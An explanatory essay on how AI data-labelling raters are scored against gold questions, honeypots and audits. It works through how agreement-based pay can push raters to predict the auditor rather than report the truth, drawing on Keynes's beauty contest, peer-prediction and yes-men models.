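# Gold questions, audits and the incentive for raters to predict the auditor

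## How raters are scored, and what Keynes's beauty contest is

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of people, called raters, to label, compare and score material. The answer a rater records for one item is a label. Employers cannot easily tell whether a label is good, so they score raters by how often their labels match an auditor's answers. The auditor can be the author of an answer key, a reviewer who rechecks finished work, or sometimes an automated checker. The score can determine whether a rater gets more work, loses pay or loses the job. This gives raters a reason to be careful, but also a reason to predict the auditor's answer, which is not always the correct one.

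OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one such operation. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors there read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. A simpler format shows the rater two answers and asks which is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how those choices shape the chatbot. The developer first trains a reward model, which assigns a number r to any answer. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is usually modelled as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' labels as well as possible, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip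 the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Either way, the chatbot can pick up a habit that many raters share.

### Gold questions at entry

A gold question is an item whose answer the employer fixes in advance and uses to score raters. These answers make up the answer key. Many employers first use gold questions as an entrance exam.

Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* shows how this works on one large labelling platform. The employer uploads a dataset, designs the job, and picks some items from the dataset as test questions. For each question, the employer enters the correct answer and the reason for it, and may accept more than one answer. The employer then sets the number of questions in the quiz and a minimum accuracy. Only raters who reach that minimum go on to the work. Those who fail may get nothing for their time. In a survey of American data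 workers by the trade union CWA, 53% said they weren't paid for qualifying tests.

The platform shows raters the right answer and the reason for it unless the employer hides this, so the quiz also works as training. Raters can contest a question as unfair or wrong, but the employer who wrote the answer key also decides these challenges. If the employer edits or disables the question, the platform recalculates the scores, and people who had failed because of it can return. The employer can also click "Pass Review", which marks the question as valid no matter how many raters missed or contested it.

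Some gold questions have answers that leave raters very little to dispute. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta collected 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers from 3,603 raters in five countries. Every rater first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in that phase were attention tests. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project, and one response is an essay while the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A rater will pick the same response whether they try to guess what Meta wants or simply read the responses. The team removed anyone who failed two attention tests, and held back each group of 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85% of its attention tests.

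### Honeypots during the work

To check whether raters stay careful after the initial quiz, employers use honeypots, which are gold questions hidden among ordinary items so that raters do not know when they are being tested. *Create Honeypot Tasks* (2025), from the labelling software company Dataloop, contrasts a qualification test at the start with honeypots, which measure accuracy continuously. As with the quiz, employers score the answers against a key they prepared.

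The usual result is an agreement score, the share of checked items on which the rater's label matches the auditor's. Kili Technology's *Honeypot overview* defines its honeypot score similarly, as the level of agreement between a human label and the reference label. The same page calls the reference "ground truth" and the score an indicator of accuracy, but the score indicates accuracy only if the reference label is correct.

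Appen's platform normally shows raters the answer to a test question after they respond, even when the question appeared during real work. With the "Hide Answer" option on, raters don't see the answer or any sign that the item was a test. Appen recommends the option to employers who worry that raters are sharing test questions, but concedes that raters then learn nothing from their mistakes. A rater on a job with hidden answers may find out about a low score only when the work stops.

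A rater can be judged on only a few gold questions. *Quality Control*, a manual page for the open-source labelling tool Potato, gives a sample configuration with one gold question in every 20 items, a minimum accuracy of 70%, and a first evaluation after ten gold questions. A rater would therefore label roughly 200 items before the first evaluation. If every question has two possible answers, a rater who guesses at random has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven of the ten right. With four possible answers, the chance is below half a per cent.

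Potato only lists low scorers for the administrator, who decides what to do about them. Appen's system automatically removes raters who fall below the threshold, according to an older guide, and the current guide adds that the employer can discard the work they have already done. By default, even a good rater has to stop when there are no unseen test questions left.

### Audits of finished work

In an audit, a reviewer judges a sample of a rater's finished work. The reviewer's conclusion about each item serves as the reference answer, since no answer key exists beforehand. The rater learns of that conclusion days later or never.

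The mild version resembles teaching. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes building a dataset of safety labels to train filters that screen chatbot conversations. Two or three times a week, the project's leads rechecked a random 15% of completed items. They sent each rater the corrections, with brief explanations that referred to the guidelines. Between batches, raters had at least one full working day to correct their own earlier labels. A low score led to more guidance. The corrections could also change labels that no lead had checked, because raters read them before revising the rest of their work.

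Preference labelling, in which raters say which answer they like better, is harder to audit, because a reviewer who disagrees with a rater has not shown that the rater is wrong. The Meta team therefore audited raters' explanations. Its instructions asked raters for their personal opinion and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." In the training phase, internal auditors and the labelling vendor's managers graded a random sample from more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. In the main phase, raters had to justify 28% of their choices in writing. The audits in both phases focused on the written reasons. Raters could lose the job for two or more poor justifications, pasted text or suspected use of AI. Across all its checks, the team removed more than 350 people. This seems a sensible way to test for effort without grading taste, though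 raters can still try to guess what sort of explanation the grader likes.

Other projects do push raters towards a common answer. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, used 29 professional raters and required two of them, labelling independently, to reach 90% agreement. The raters settled discrepancies by discussion, using the written guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Serious disputes went to the data delivery team, then to the operations team, and finally to the developers of the algorithm. The labels also went through a further series of reviews. Raters in such a project answer to several levels of auditor, the highest being the people who will use the labels.

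In the harshest audits, reviewers do not tell raters what raised suspicion. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. Reviewers look for signs that a rater has used AI, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion, and must not reveal which signs they found, since that would help cheats to hide. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, said that it removes people immediately once it has confirmed AI use. One rater who admitted using AI received a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

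In the CWA survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. People who answer a union's survey may well have more grievances than most, so these percentages probably do not apply to all raters. In the same research, a former rater with expertise in business described how a reviewer without that expertise marked a response down. An appeal was possible in principle, but managers advised doing more good work and letting the average recover.

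### Why employers check at all

Some raters do not try. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about paying "zero attention to the results" and picking at random, or picking the worst output on purpose. An employer who receives a thousand labels cannot see which were picked at random. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side must make an effort that the other side cannot observe. The finished chatbot does not reveal who did this either, because the developer pools one rater's labels with those of many others and often with AI-generated data. Liu and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%.

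Their model of a rater makes plain what an agreement score can and cannot detect. Suppose a rater considers a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a coin-flip item with two options, the rater matches the expert half the time. On a careful item, the chance of a match depends on how far the two people's preferences line up. Liu and colleagues measure this by a number c, which runs from −1 for certain disagreement through 0 to 1 for certain agreement. If c stands for the average over all items, the expected agreement score is

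(1 + cη) / 2.

A rater who never reads anything gets 50%. More effort raises the score as long as c is positive, which is why the check works. But the score depends only on the product of effort and likeness to the expert. A rater who reads everything (η = 1) but whose preferences line up only weakly with the expert's (c = 0.2) can expect 60%. A second rater who flips a coin on half the items (η = 0.5) but whose preferences are closer to the expert's (c = 0.6) can expect 65%, so an employer with a cut-off between the two scores would dismiss the rater who read everything.

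Telling slack raters from diligent ones also takes a lot of checking. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level, even in the best case, where the expert knows the true preference probabilities. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check of that size would cover 10% to 50% of the output. A company with the money for so many expert hours could, they remark, simply have the experts do the labelling, but it would then need some way to assess the experts.

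### Keynes's newspaper competition

Using other raters as the reference costs less than using an expert. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors as graders, and a separate quality team could exclude a grader for failing attention checks or for low agreement with the other graders. The team excluded one person, and putting that person's 14 reviews back moved the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. Still, a rater who knows of such a rule has a reason to think about what the others will answer. The best-known description of where that leads is Keynes's beauty contest, which comes from his writing on investment.

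Chapter 12 of John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) is about how investors form expectations. Keynes argued that most professional investors use their skill mostly to predict what the market will pay for a share in a few months, rather than what the business will earn over its life. He did not think this foolish, because it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 three months later.

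Keynes compared this to a newspaper competition in which each competitor picks the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. Picking one's own favourites is therefore a poor strategy. Picking the faces that most people find prettiest is better, but the other competitors are also guessing what others will pick. So each competitor tries to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees".

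Game theorists now count these steps from zero. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes a level-0 player who votes by personal taste, a level-1 player who assumes that everyone else does so and votes for the likely favourite, and a level-2 player who assumes that the others are already guessing about each other. In a numerical variant, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees that, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and so on down to 0. In experiments, people do not follow this reasoning all the way to 0.

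Every competitor in the newspaper game could privately find the same face the prettiest and still vote for another, if each expected the rest to do so. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) proves a version of this for labelling. If an employer has no gold questions and rewards raters for agreeing with one another, and the raters share a prejudice that carries no information about the true labels, there is always an equilibrium (a situation in which no rater gains by changing course alone) where everybody reports the prejudice, including those who know better. Its example is teaching assistants who mark an exam and expect a reward for matching each other's marks. If they shared a preference for neat handwriting, they could all mark by that instead. A small number of gold questions usually breaks the equilibrium, because reporting the prejudice on those questions scores worse than answering correctly.

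Gold questions largely solve the problem of the beauty contest. They replace the crowd with a single auditor, who has already written down the answers and isn't trying to guess what the raters will say. Raters no longer need to guess what other raters are guessing, at least until someone starts scoring the auditor. But a rater can still set aside what seems true and report what the auditor probably wrote. Keynes's competitors gave up no accuracy by guessing this way, because no face was the correct answer. Many of the items that raters see do have a correct answer, or at least an honest one, and the employer is paying to find it out. The employer therefore needs to know when matching the auditor differs from being right.

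## What a rater paid for agreement does best to report

Suppose a rater labels chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, earns a small bonus each time a label matches the auditor's, and cares only about the bonus. Few people are quite like that, but the assumption shows what the bonus encourages. The rater does best to choose whichever label the auditor is more likely to give. Often that label is also more likely to be correct, and a little algebra shows when it isn't.

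### The threshold for saying yes

Let q be the probability, given everything the rater can see, that the response really is unsafe. The auditor can go wrong in two ways. Let a be the share of unsafe responses that the auditor marks as safe, and b the share of safe responses that the auditor marks as unsafe. The auditor then says yes with probability

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

The term with a in it covers unsafe responses that the auditor catches. The other covers safe responses that the auditor flags by mistake. A rater who wants a match should say yes when the total is above one half, which works out as

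q > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

This holds as long as a + b is below 1, meaning that the auditor says yes more often to unsafe responses than to safe ones. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) point out in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that if a + b were 1, the auditor's answers would be unrelated to the truth.

The same threshold appears in machine learning. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives it for an algorithm that learns to classify things from examples, some of which are mislabelled. An algorithm that minimizes its disagreements with faulty labels is in the same position as a rater who wants as many matches as possible with a faulty auditor, so results about mislabelled training data often carry over to raters.

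Suppose the auditor errs at the same rate in both directions, so that a = b. The threshold is then (1/2 − a) / (1 − 2a), which equals 1/2 for any error rate below one half. The rater should say yes exactly when yes is more likely than not to be true, so honesty pays even with a poor auditor, though by a smaller margin. A rater who is 80% sure that a response is safe, and says so, will match an auditor with 10% error rates 74% of the time, which is 48 percentage points more often than if the rater had called it unsafe. With 40% error rates, the match rate falls to 56% and the advantage to 12 points.

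An over-cautious auditor might have a = 0.05 and b = 0.40, missing few unsafe responses but flagging 40% of the safe ones. The threshold then falls to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. A rater who is 80% sure that a response is safe has a q of 0.2, which is above the threshold, and so does best to call it unsafe. The gain is tiny, since "unsafe" matches the auditor 51% of the time and "safe" 49%, but it grows quickly with doubt. A rater who is only 60% sure that the response is safe would match 62% of the time by saying "unsafe" and 38% by honestly saying "safe". Most of the damage is therefore likely to be on the harder items, where the employer probably most needs a rater's own judgement.

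If b rises to 0.60 and a stays at 0.05, the threshold drops below zero, and the rater does best to label every response unsafe. This holds even when the rater is certain that a response is safe, because the auditor will call it unsafe 60% of the time. Raters who read the response carefully submit the same label as raters who never open it, so the employer learns nothing from either.

An employer who knew a and b could correct all this by paying unequal bonuses. Natarajan and colleagues worked out the right weights for their algorithms. For raters, the employer would pay (1 + a − b)/2 for a match on an item that the auditor marked unsafe, and (1 − a + b)/2 for a match on one that the auditor marked safe. With the over-cautious auditor and a scale in dollars, the bonuses are 32.5 cents and 67.5 cents, and the threshold returns to exactly one half. The correction works even at b = 0.60. But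 to measure a and b, the employer would need to know the truth about a fair number of items, and an employer who found that an auditor wrongly flags 40% of safe responses would presumably retrain the auditor first.

### Which errors change the rater's answer

In the rater's calculation, a and b are the rater's beliefs about the auditor, which may be wrong. A rater who has no idea which way the auditor errs will treat a and b as equal and report honestly, even if the auditor leans heavily to one side. That rater will lose bonuses without knowing why. The auditor's errors can therefore give raters a reason to report dishonestly only if raters recognise a pattern in them.

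Raters usually recognise an auditor's errors item by item, so those errors can affect their reports more than the average error rates suggest. Suppose an auditor is right 95% of the time on most responses but wrongly flags 60% of the safe ones that mention medicines. If a tenth of safe responses mention medicines, the auditor's overall b is only about 0.11, and a rater who knew just the overall rates would lower the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.47. A rater who has spotted the pattern will answer honestly on most items but call every response that mentions medicines unsafe. An auditor quirk is a systematic error or preference, like this one, that raters can recognise and anticipate.

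A rater who can tell where an auditor is unreliable doesn't yet have a reason to answer dishonestly. Auditors probably make more mistakes on long or technical responses, and raters can see which responses those are. But Menon and colleagues proved that even when the error rate varies arbitrarily from item to item, the errors don't change the best yes/no answer on any item, as long as they are equally likely in both directions and their rate is below one half. To gain from dishonesty, the rater has to know which way the auditor is likely to err on an item.

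Looking for such a lean does not require knowing the right answer for most items. In *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) use toss-up items, where even an expert could not say which answer is right. If errors are equally likely in both directions, about half of these items should be labelled yes. Otherwise the share is (1 − a + b)/2, which is 67.5% for the over-cautious auditor. Their test fits a statistical model to the labels and checks whether its prediction for the toss-up items is too far from one half. They concede that such items can be hard to find, but the test also works with items that are only roughly balanced.

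Even-handed auditor error does change what raters should flag when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an employer considers missing an unsafe response four times as bad as a false alarm, and so wants raters to flag anything with at least a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the employer sets the penalties for mismatches in that ratio and the auditor errs 10% of the time in each direction, the rater does best to flag anything with more than a 12.5% chance of being unsafe. Menon and colleagues show that this kind of error leaves the threshold unchanged only when it is one half.

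Grades on a numerical scale behave much like yes/no labels. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, consider a rater whose penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the rater's grade and a superior's. If the two people's random errors are independent, the expected penalty is proportional to

rater's variance + superior's variance + (rater's bias − superior's bias)².

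Variance here measures how much a person's grades scatter, and bias is how far they are off on average. The superior's variance adds to the rater's penalty however the rater grades, so it gives no reason to change a grade. But the rater can reduce the penalty by matching the superior's bias. If the superior marks every essay one point too high, a rater who wants the smallest penalty should do the same.

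### One judge or a crowd

This is simpler than Keynes's beauty contest, because the rater is guessing the answer of one judge who isn't trying to predict the raters. That is true of whoever writes an answer key, and of a reviewer who checks finished work, provided that nobody is scoring the reviewer. How much harm the guessing does depends on the judge.

Predicting a good judge's answers may even improve accuracy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 online participants made forecasts on ten questions. One group had no incentive to be accurate, and another earned money according to what actually happened. The experimenters told a third group that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The third group's forecasts were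 significantly more accurate than those of the group with no incentive. Lehmann suggests that participants may have taken the superforecasters' predictions to be close to the truth, and much closer than their own. If so, they had no reason to separate what was true from what the superforecasters would say. A rater with a degree in pharmacology may have such a reason when the reviewer has no such training, because the rater may expect the reviewer to be wrong.

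Scoring raters against the majority is the true beauty contest, because the reference answer depends on what the other raters are guessing. An early version was a computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them if their descriptions matched. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know which kind it is. Lehmann calls such schemes "disguised guessing games" about majority opinion. At best they collect what everybody already knows, unless players wrongly assume that most people share their own view and therefore report it honestly.

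That example loses only a detail, but much more can be lost when the evidence comes in degrees and the answer must be yes or no. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) analyse graders who earn a reward for matching another grader, which is much like matching the majority. Each grader forms a numerical impression of an essay, equal to its real quality plus a personal error. Quality and error both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The teacher announces a pass mark for these impressions.

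With a pass mark of 0, the scheme works. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay, and does best to pass it, since there's about a 52% chance that the other grader's impression is also above 0. Suppose the teacher raises the pass mark to 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should still pass the essay. But half of any high impression is, on average, personal error, so this grader expects the other grader's impression to be around 0.055. The grader puts the chance that it exceeds 0.1 at only 48%, and so does best to fail the essay.

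If the graders closest to the line reason like this, the pass mark they use rises to, say, 0.13. Graders just above 0.13 then reason the same way, and the mark rises again. Eventually everyone fails every essay and the grades contain no information. If the pass mark starts below 0, it falls until everyone passes every essay. Even a mark of 0 lasts only if graders apply it exactly, because any small error starts it rising or falling. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that in this example their more realistic assumption makes a useful scheme "entirely useless".

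With the same numbers, having graders match a single auditor is much safer than having them match each other. Suppose the auditor forms impressions the same way the graders do and always passes an essay when his impression is above 0.1. A grader should then pass an essay when the auditor's impression is likely to be above 0.1, which requires the grader's own impression to be above 0.2. The grader's threshold stays at 0.2 because the auditor doesn't react to the graders. This is also the right threshold if the teacher wants to know which essays have a real quality above 0.1, since a grader with an impression of 0.2 should think that exactly as likely as not. Graders who try to match each other raise their thresholds past 0.2.

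The drift requires only a line that is slightly off centre, not a shared prejudice. Raters who do share a prejudice, like the teaching assistants who favour neat handwriting, can reach the bad outcome in one step. *Crowd & Prejudice* also proves that the employer cannot detect such a prejudice from the labels. Any pattern of agreement among honest, well-informed raters could also come from a shared prejudice, so any rule that accepts the honest raters' labels must also accept the prejudiced raters' labels. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) observes that raters can even agree perfectly without a plausible prejudice or any effort, by all giving the same answer every time.

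### Auditors who answer to other auditors

Many auditors are audited too. At OpenAI, for instance, contractors review other contractors. A reviewer whose score depends on a senior reviewer has a reason to predict what the senior reviewer would say. The rater being reviewed then has to guess what the reviewer thinks the senior reviewer thinks, and each extra layer of review adds another degree of guessing, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

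Unlike the newspaper competition, a chain of command has a top. De Alfaro and colleagues study a hierarchy headed by a supervisor who rarely makes mistakes, in which everybody labels items and each person below the supervisor shares one item with a superior, whose answer serves as the reference. They prove that if the penalty for a mismatch is large enough, everybody does best to work hard enough to keep their error rate below a set limit, however many layers there are. The proof goes down one level at a time. The people directly below the supervisor do best to be accurate because the supervisor is accurate. That makes them reliable references for the next level, and so on to the bottom. The supervisor's workload stays the same as the workforce grows, whereas if the supervisor checked every worker directly, the number of checks would grow in proportion to the number of workers.

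This reassuring result depends on what kind of mistakes people make. In the yes/no version, each person's error rate is the same whichever answer is true, so a = b at every layer. In the version with grades, de Alfaro and colleagues assume that the supervisor has no bias and that the workers' biases average out to zero. If the supervisor did have a known bias, their penalty formula would give each level a reason to copy the level above. An extra point of generosity at the top could then reach the bottom level in full.

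The workers also need to know their level in the hierarchy. Suppose that 1,000 of them don't, that each superior checks ten people, and that everyone else gives the same answer to every item. A worker who also gives that answer has only a 1% chance of being checked by the supervisor and marked wrong, while one who gives a different, true answer will disagree with the checker 99% of the time. Giving the constant answer is therefore an equilibrium, and workers are again rewarded for matching each other rather than for telling the truth. De Alfaro and colleagues find that employers can prevent this by telling workers their level. Employers don't have to reveal who checks whom, which could let workers collude with their checkers.

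### When the auditor's answer is right by definition

The derivation assumes that an item has a true answer apart from the auditor's. An employer could fairly object that much of the work has no such answer. If a company wants a cheerful chatbot and asks a rater which of two responses has the better tone, the right answer is the one the company wants. There are then no auditor errors, so a and b are both zero, and the rater's job is to predict the auditor. Some employers describe gold questions this way. The notes to one crowdsourced language dataset, whose raters had to stay above 70% on the gold questions, describe accuracy on those questions as a measure of how well raters understand "the job owner's intent".

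Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the best account of when this objection works. Coyne distinguishes three purposes a rater's judgement can serve. It can extend the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, and then they may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. It can be evidence about something else, such as whether a claim is true or whether a community finds a remark offensive. Or it can have authority of its own, if the raters are a representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by the raters' decisions.

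Coyne regards testing against the designers' gold answers as a clear sign of the extension model, and has a good example in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The OpenAI researchers who built it wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and when choosing raters they used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft cut-off. A rater who worked out what the researchers wanted was therefore doing what they had asked.

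This certainly covers tone, style and a company's rules about what its product may discuss, but Coyne does not extend it to facts. For the question of whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, Coyne recommends treating raters as sources of evidence, since the designers have no special knowledge of the matter. Designers may also want their own preferences to follow something else. If they want the chatbot to avoid answers that are really harmful, they should pick raters who are good at recognising harm, not at predicting what the designers think. Most employers are probably in this position on most factual questions, since it's hard to imagine one wanting the wrong dose because the answer key has it.

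However, Coyne seems too quick to count all gold questions as extensions of the designers' judgement. When an employer looks up a dose in a reliable reference work and puts it in the key, a rater who matches the key has shown some knowledge of medicine, even though the employer entered the answer.

Even when the employer's wishes determine the right answer, the auditor is often someone other than the employer. The person who wrote the key may have misread the policy, and a contractor who reviews 200 items a day will sometimes misapply it. Appen's platform lets employers edit or disable a gold question after raters contest it, which would make little sense if the key were right by definition. For policy questions, a and b measure how often the auditor departs from what the employer would say after reconsidering carefully. They may well be smaller than on factual questions, but they aren't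 zero, and a rater can learn to anticipate these departures too.

A single label often mixes these kinds of question. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that such an instruction leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words, so different raters will answer different questions. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. At a company that scores raters on agreement and pays them for it, the safest reading of a vague instruction is whatever the auditor seems to mean by it.

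If raters are asked only which response is better, a rater who knows that the auditor likes friendly answers may pick a friendly one that gives the wrong dose, and get a higher agreement score for it. Coyne proposes splitting the work into separate questions, and choosing and checking raters differently for each. A company could score judgements of tone against its own staff's answers, and judgements of dosage against a pharmacist's. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much a friendly tone counts against a wrong dose. It would also make it harder for a company to say that it relied on independent experts when it had selected them for agreeing with its staff.

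## Why paying for effort can cost honesty

An employer could remove the temptation to predict the auditor by paying raters the same amount whatever they answer, but this would also remove their financial reason to read the items. Economists have studied this trade-off in ordinary firms, where managers often judge staff subjectively because they have no better measure. The classic account, Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), argues that workers conform to their supervisors' opinions because firms need to pay for effort, and that a firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest.

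*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on how information goes wrong inside organisations, attributes yes-men to subjective evaluation rather than to vain managers or servile workers. A manager who sincerely wants the truth may still pay people to depart from it.

### A hint of the manager's opinion

The economist Robin Hanson gives a plain version of the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A manager needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can investigate, and more work reduces the likely error. The manager has an estimate too, though a less accurate one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can only reward the worker for coming close to the manager's own estimate. This encourages work because both estimates scatter around the truth, so a worker who gets closer to the truth also gets closer to the manager's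 estimate, on average.

A hint of what the manager thinks about an item can give a worker a reason to misreport. In the grading formula of de Alfaro and colleagues, only a superior's known bias gave anyone a reason to change a grade. Random errors didn't, because the person being graded against the superior couldn't foresee them. A hint makes part of the error on that item foreseeable, so even an unbiased auditor can lead workers to report something other than the truth.

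Suppose a rater grades an essay out of 100 and earns more the closer the grade is to the auditor's. Let the error variance be 1 for a rater who reads carefully and 2 for the auditor. The rater has also heard roughly what the auditor thought of the essay, and this hint strays from the auditor's actual grade with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent and nobody had any expectation about the essay beforehand, the best-paid grade is a weighted average of the rater's own impression and the hint. The weight on the hint is

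(rater's variance + auditor's variance) / (sum of all three variances),

which is 3/4. A rater who only wanted to get the essay's real quality right would also use the hint, since the auditor did read the essay, but would give it a weight of

rater's variance / (sum of all three variances),

which is 1/4. If the rater's own impression is 40 and the hint points to 60, the honest estimate is 45 and the best-paid one is 55. The two weights differ by the auditor's variance divided by the sum, so the less reliable the auditor is, the more the rater shades.

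Some movement towards the auditor is therefore honest. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) makes the same point about instructions. People lean towards an instruction that their own evidence contradicts, because the instruction also contains information. The paper also describes the opposite type, who disobeys to look able when nobody else can tell how good his information is. An agreement score gives raters little reason to do this, because disobedience counts as a mismatch.

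Even 45 is less useful to the auditor than 40, because the auditor already knows their own opinion and needs to hear what someone else saw in the essay.

### What the bonus buys

An auditor who understands all this can try to undo the shading. Knowing the weights and the auditor's own grade, the auditor can subtract most of the hint's influence, but not all of it, because the auditor doesn't know exactly what the rater heard. After the best possible correction, the report is worth as much as an honest grade with an error variance of

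rater's variance + (rater's variance + auditor's variance)² / hint's variance.

With the numbers above, this comes to 10. If a rater on flat pay only skims the essay, with an error variance of 4, but reports the result honestly, the auditor learns more from that rater than from the careful one on a bonus. If the hint is vague, with a variance of 9, the careful rater's figure drops to 2 and the bonus is worth paying. The two schemes are equally informative when the hint's variance is 3.

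A trade-off of this kind led Prendergast to conclude that firms may sensibly avoid incentive contracts. Prendergast also expected firms with this problem to centralise their decisions more than they otherwise would. That seems right for the essay grader, because an auditor who can learn little from shaded grades may as well rely on their own grades.

Hints also weaken the incentive to work. With the vague hint, reading carefully instead of skimming cuts the expected squared gap between the rater's grade and the auditor's from 3.6 to 2.25. With the clear hint, it cuts the gap only from 0.86 to 0.75, so the employer would have to make the bonus more than twelve times as steep to reward careful reading as much as with the vague hint. A rater who has skimmed the essay and has only a vague hint gains about twice as much by getting a clear hint as by reading the essay properly. Hanson notes that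 effort spent on getting such hints "may be richly rewarded" although it is a waste from the manager's point of view.

Hanson also objects that a manager in this position should hide his opinion until the last possible moment and keep workers from comparing notes, whereas real managers with yes-men mostly make their opinions clear and encourage people to talk. He explains that managers have their own managers, who think less of somebody whose subordinates disagree with him. This is a fair criticism of the model as applied to offices, but labelling platforms fit the model better. A honeypot with a hidden answer is almost exactly what Hanson says a manager should use. However, employers also want to teach raters, and explaining why the key's answer is "unsafe" gives raters a hint about the auditor's opinions.

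A reader of Overcoming Bias proposed testing for yes-men by announcing a fake opinion and firing everyone who agrees with it. Hanson replied that few bosses use such tests because they don't want to fire yes-men. A labelling company might want to, but the test is crude because even honest raters may move towards the fake opinion. In the essay example, an honest rater who heard a fake hint of 60 would still move from 40 to 45. The company would have to compare how far raters moved with how far they should have moved if they believed the hint. Another reader suggested judging how people reached their answers, which is close to what the Meta team did when it audited written reasons.

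The size of the bonus doesn't affect the shading if a rater cares only about money and doesn't mind lying. That rater will report 55 for a cent as readily as for a dollar. Size does matter if the rater minds lying. Suppose the rater's discomfort grows with the square of the report's distance from the honest 45, and the lost bonus grows with the square of its distance from 55. If the two matter equally, the rater reports 50. If the employer makes the bonus four times as steep, the report rises to 53, and if the employer cuts it to a quarter, the report falls to 47. Stronger pay therefore makes the grades less honest even as it gets raters to read more carefully.

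*A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies, 2022) adds such costs to the standard economic model of hidden effort. If the worker's cost of lying is high enough, the employer can offer the same contract as if nothing were hidden. Hafalir and Menzies also warn of a vicious circle, in which workers infer from incentive contracts that the employer expects dishonesty, and then feel less guilty about lying. Dirk Sliwka, an economist at the University of Bonn, found something similar for effort. The best incentives are weaker when more of the workforce is reliable, and fixed wages are best when measuring performance is expensive. Strong incentives can backfire if workers take them as a sign that most people break their agreements.

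It isn't clear how much this should reassure an employer of raters. A rater who reports "unsafe" because the auditor would say so may not feel that this is a lie, especially when the instructions are to follow the company's guidelines rather than personal judgement. Measuring raters' performance is expensive, which favours fixed wages. But fixed wages work only if enough raters read carefully without a bonus, and the contractor who told Cox about picking at random presumably did not.

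### Contracts that ask for both

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, denied that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They showed that under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The firm then achieves the first best, the outcome it could get if it could see the worker's effort and information for itself.

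A simple scheme for the essay example shows how this is possible, though it may differ from the contract in the proof. The employer asks the rater for two numbers, the rater's own impression and whatever the rater has heard about the auditor's. The employer then does the shading itself, combining the numbers with weights 1/4 and 3/4 to get 55, and pays according to how close 55 is to the auditor's grade. The rater gains nothing by lying, because truthful answers already produce the best-paid prediction. Careful reading still raises the rater's expected pay, because it improves the prediction. The employer also learns the rater's own impression, the 40 it wanted.

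To run this scheme, the employer has to know how accurate the rater and the auditor are and how good the hint is, because the right weights depend on all three. If the employer wrongly used equal weights, honest answers of 40 and 60 would produce a prediction of 50, and the rater could raise it to the best-paid 55 by claiming an impression of 50 instead of 40. Even with the right weights, some lies pay as well as the truth. Reporting 52 and 56, for example, would also produce 55. The scheme therefore relies on raters slightly preferring the truth, which is a much weaker requirement than asking them to give up money for it.

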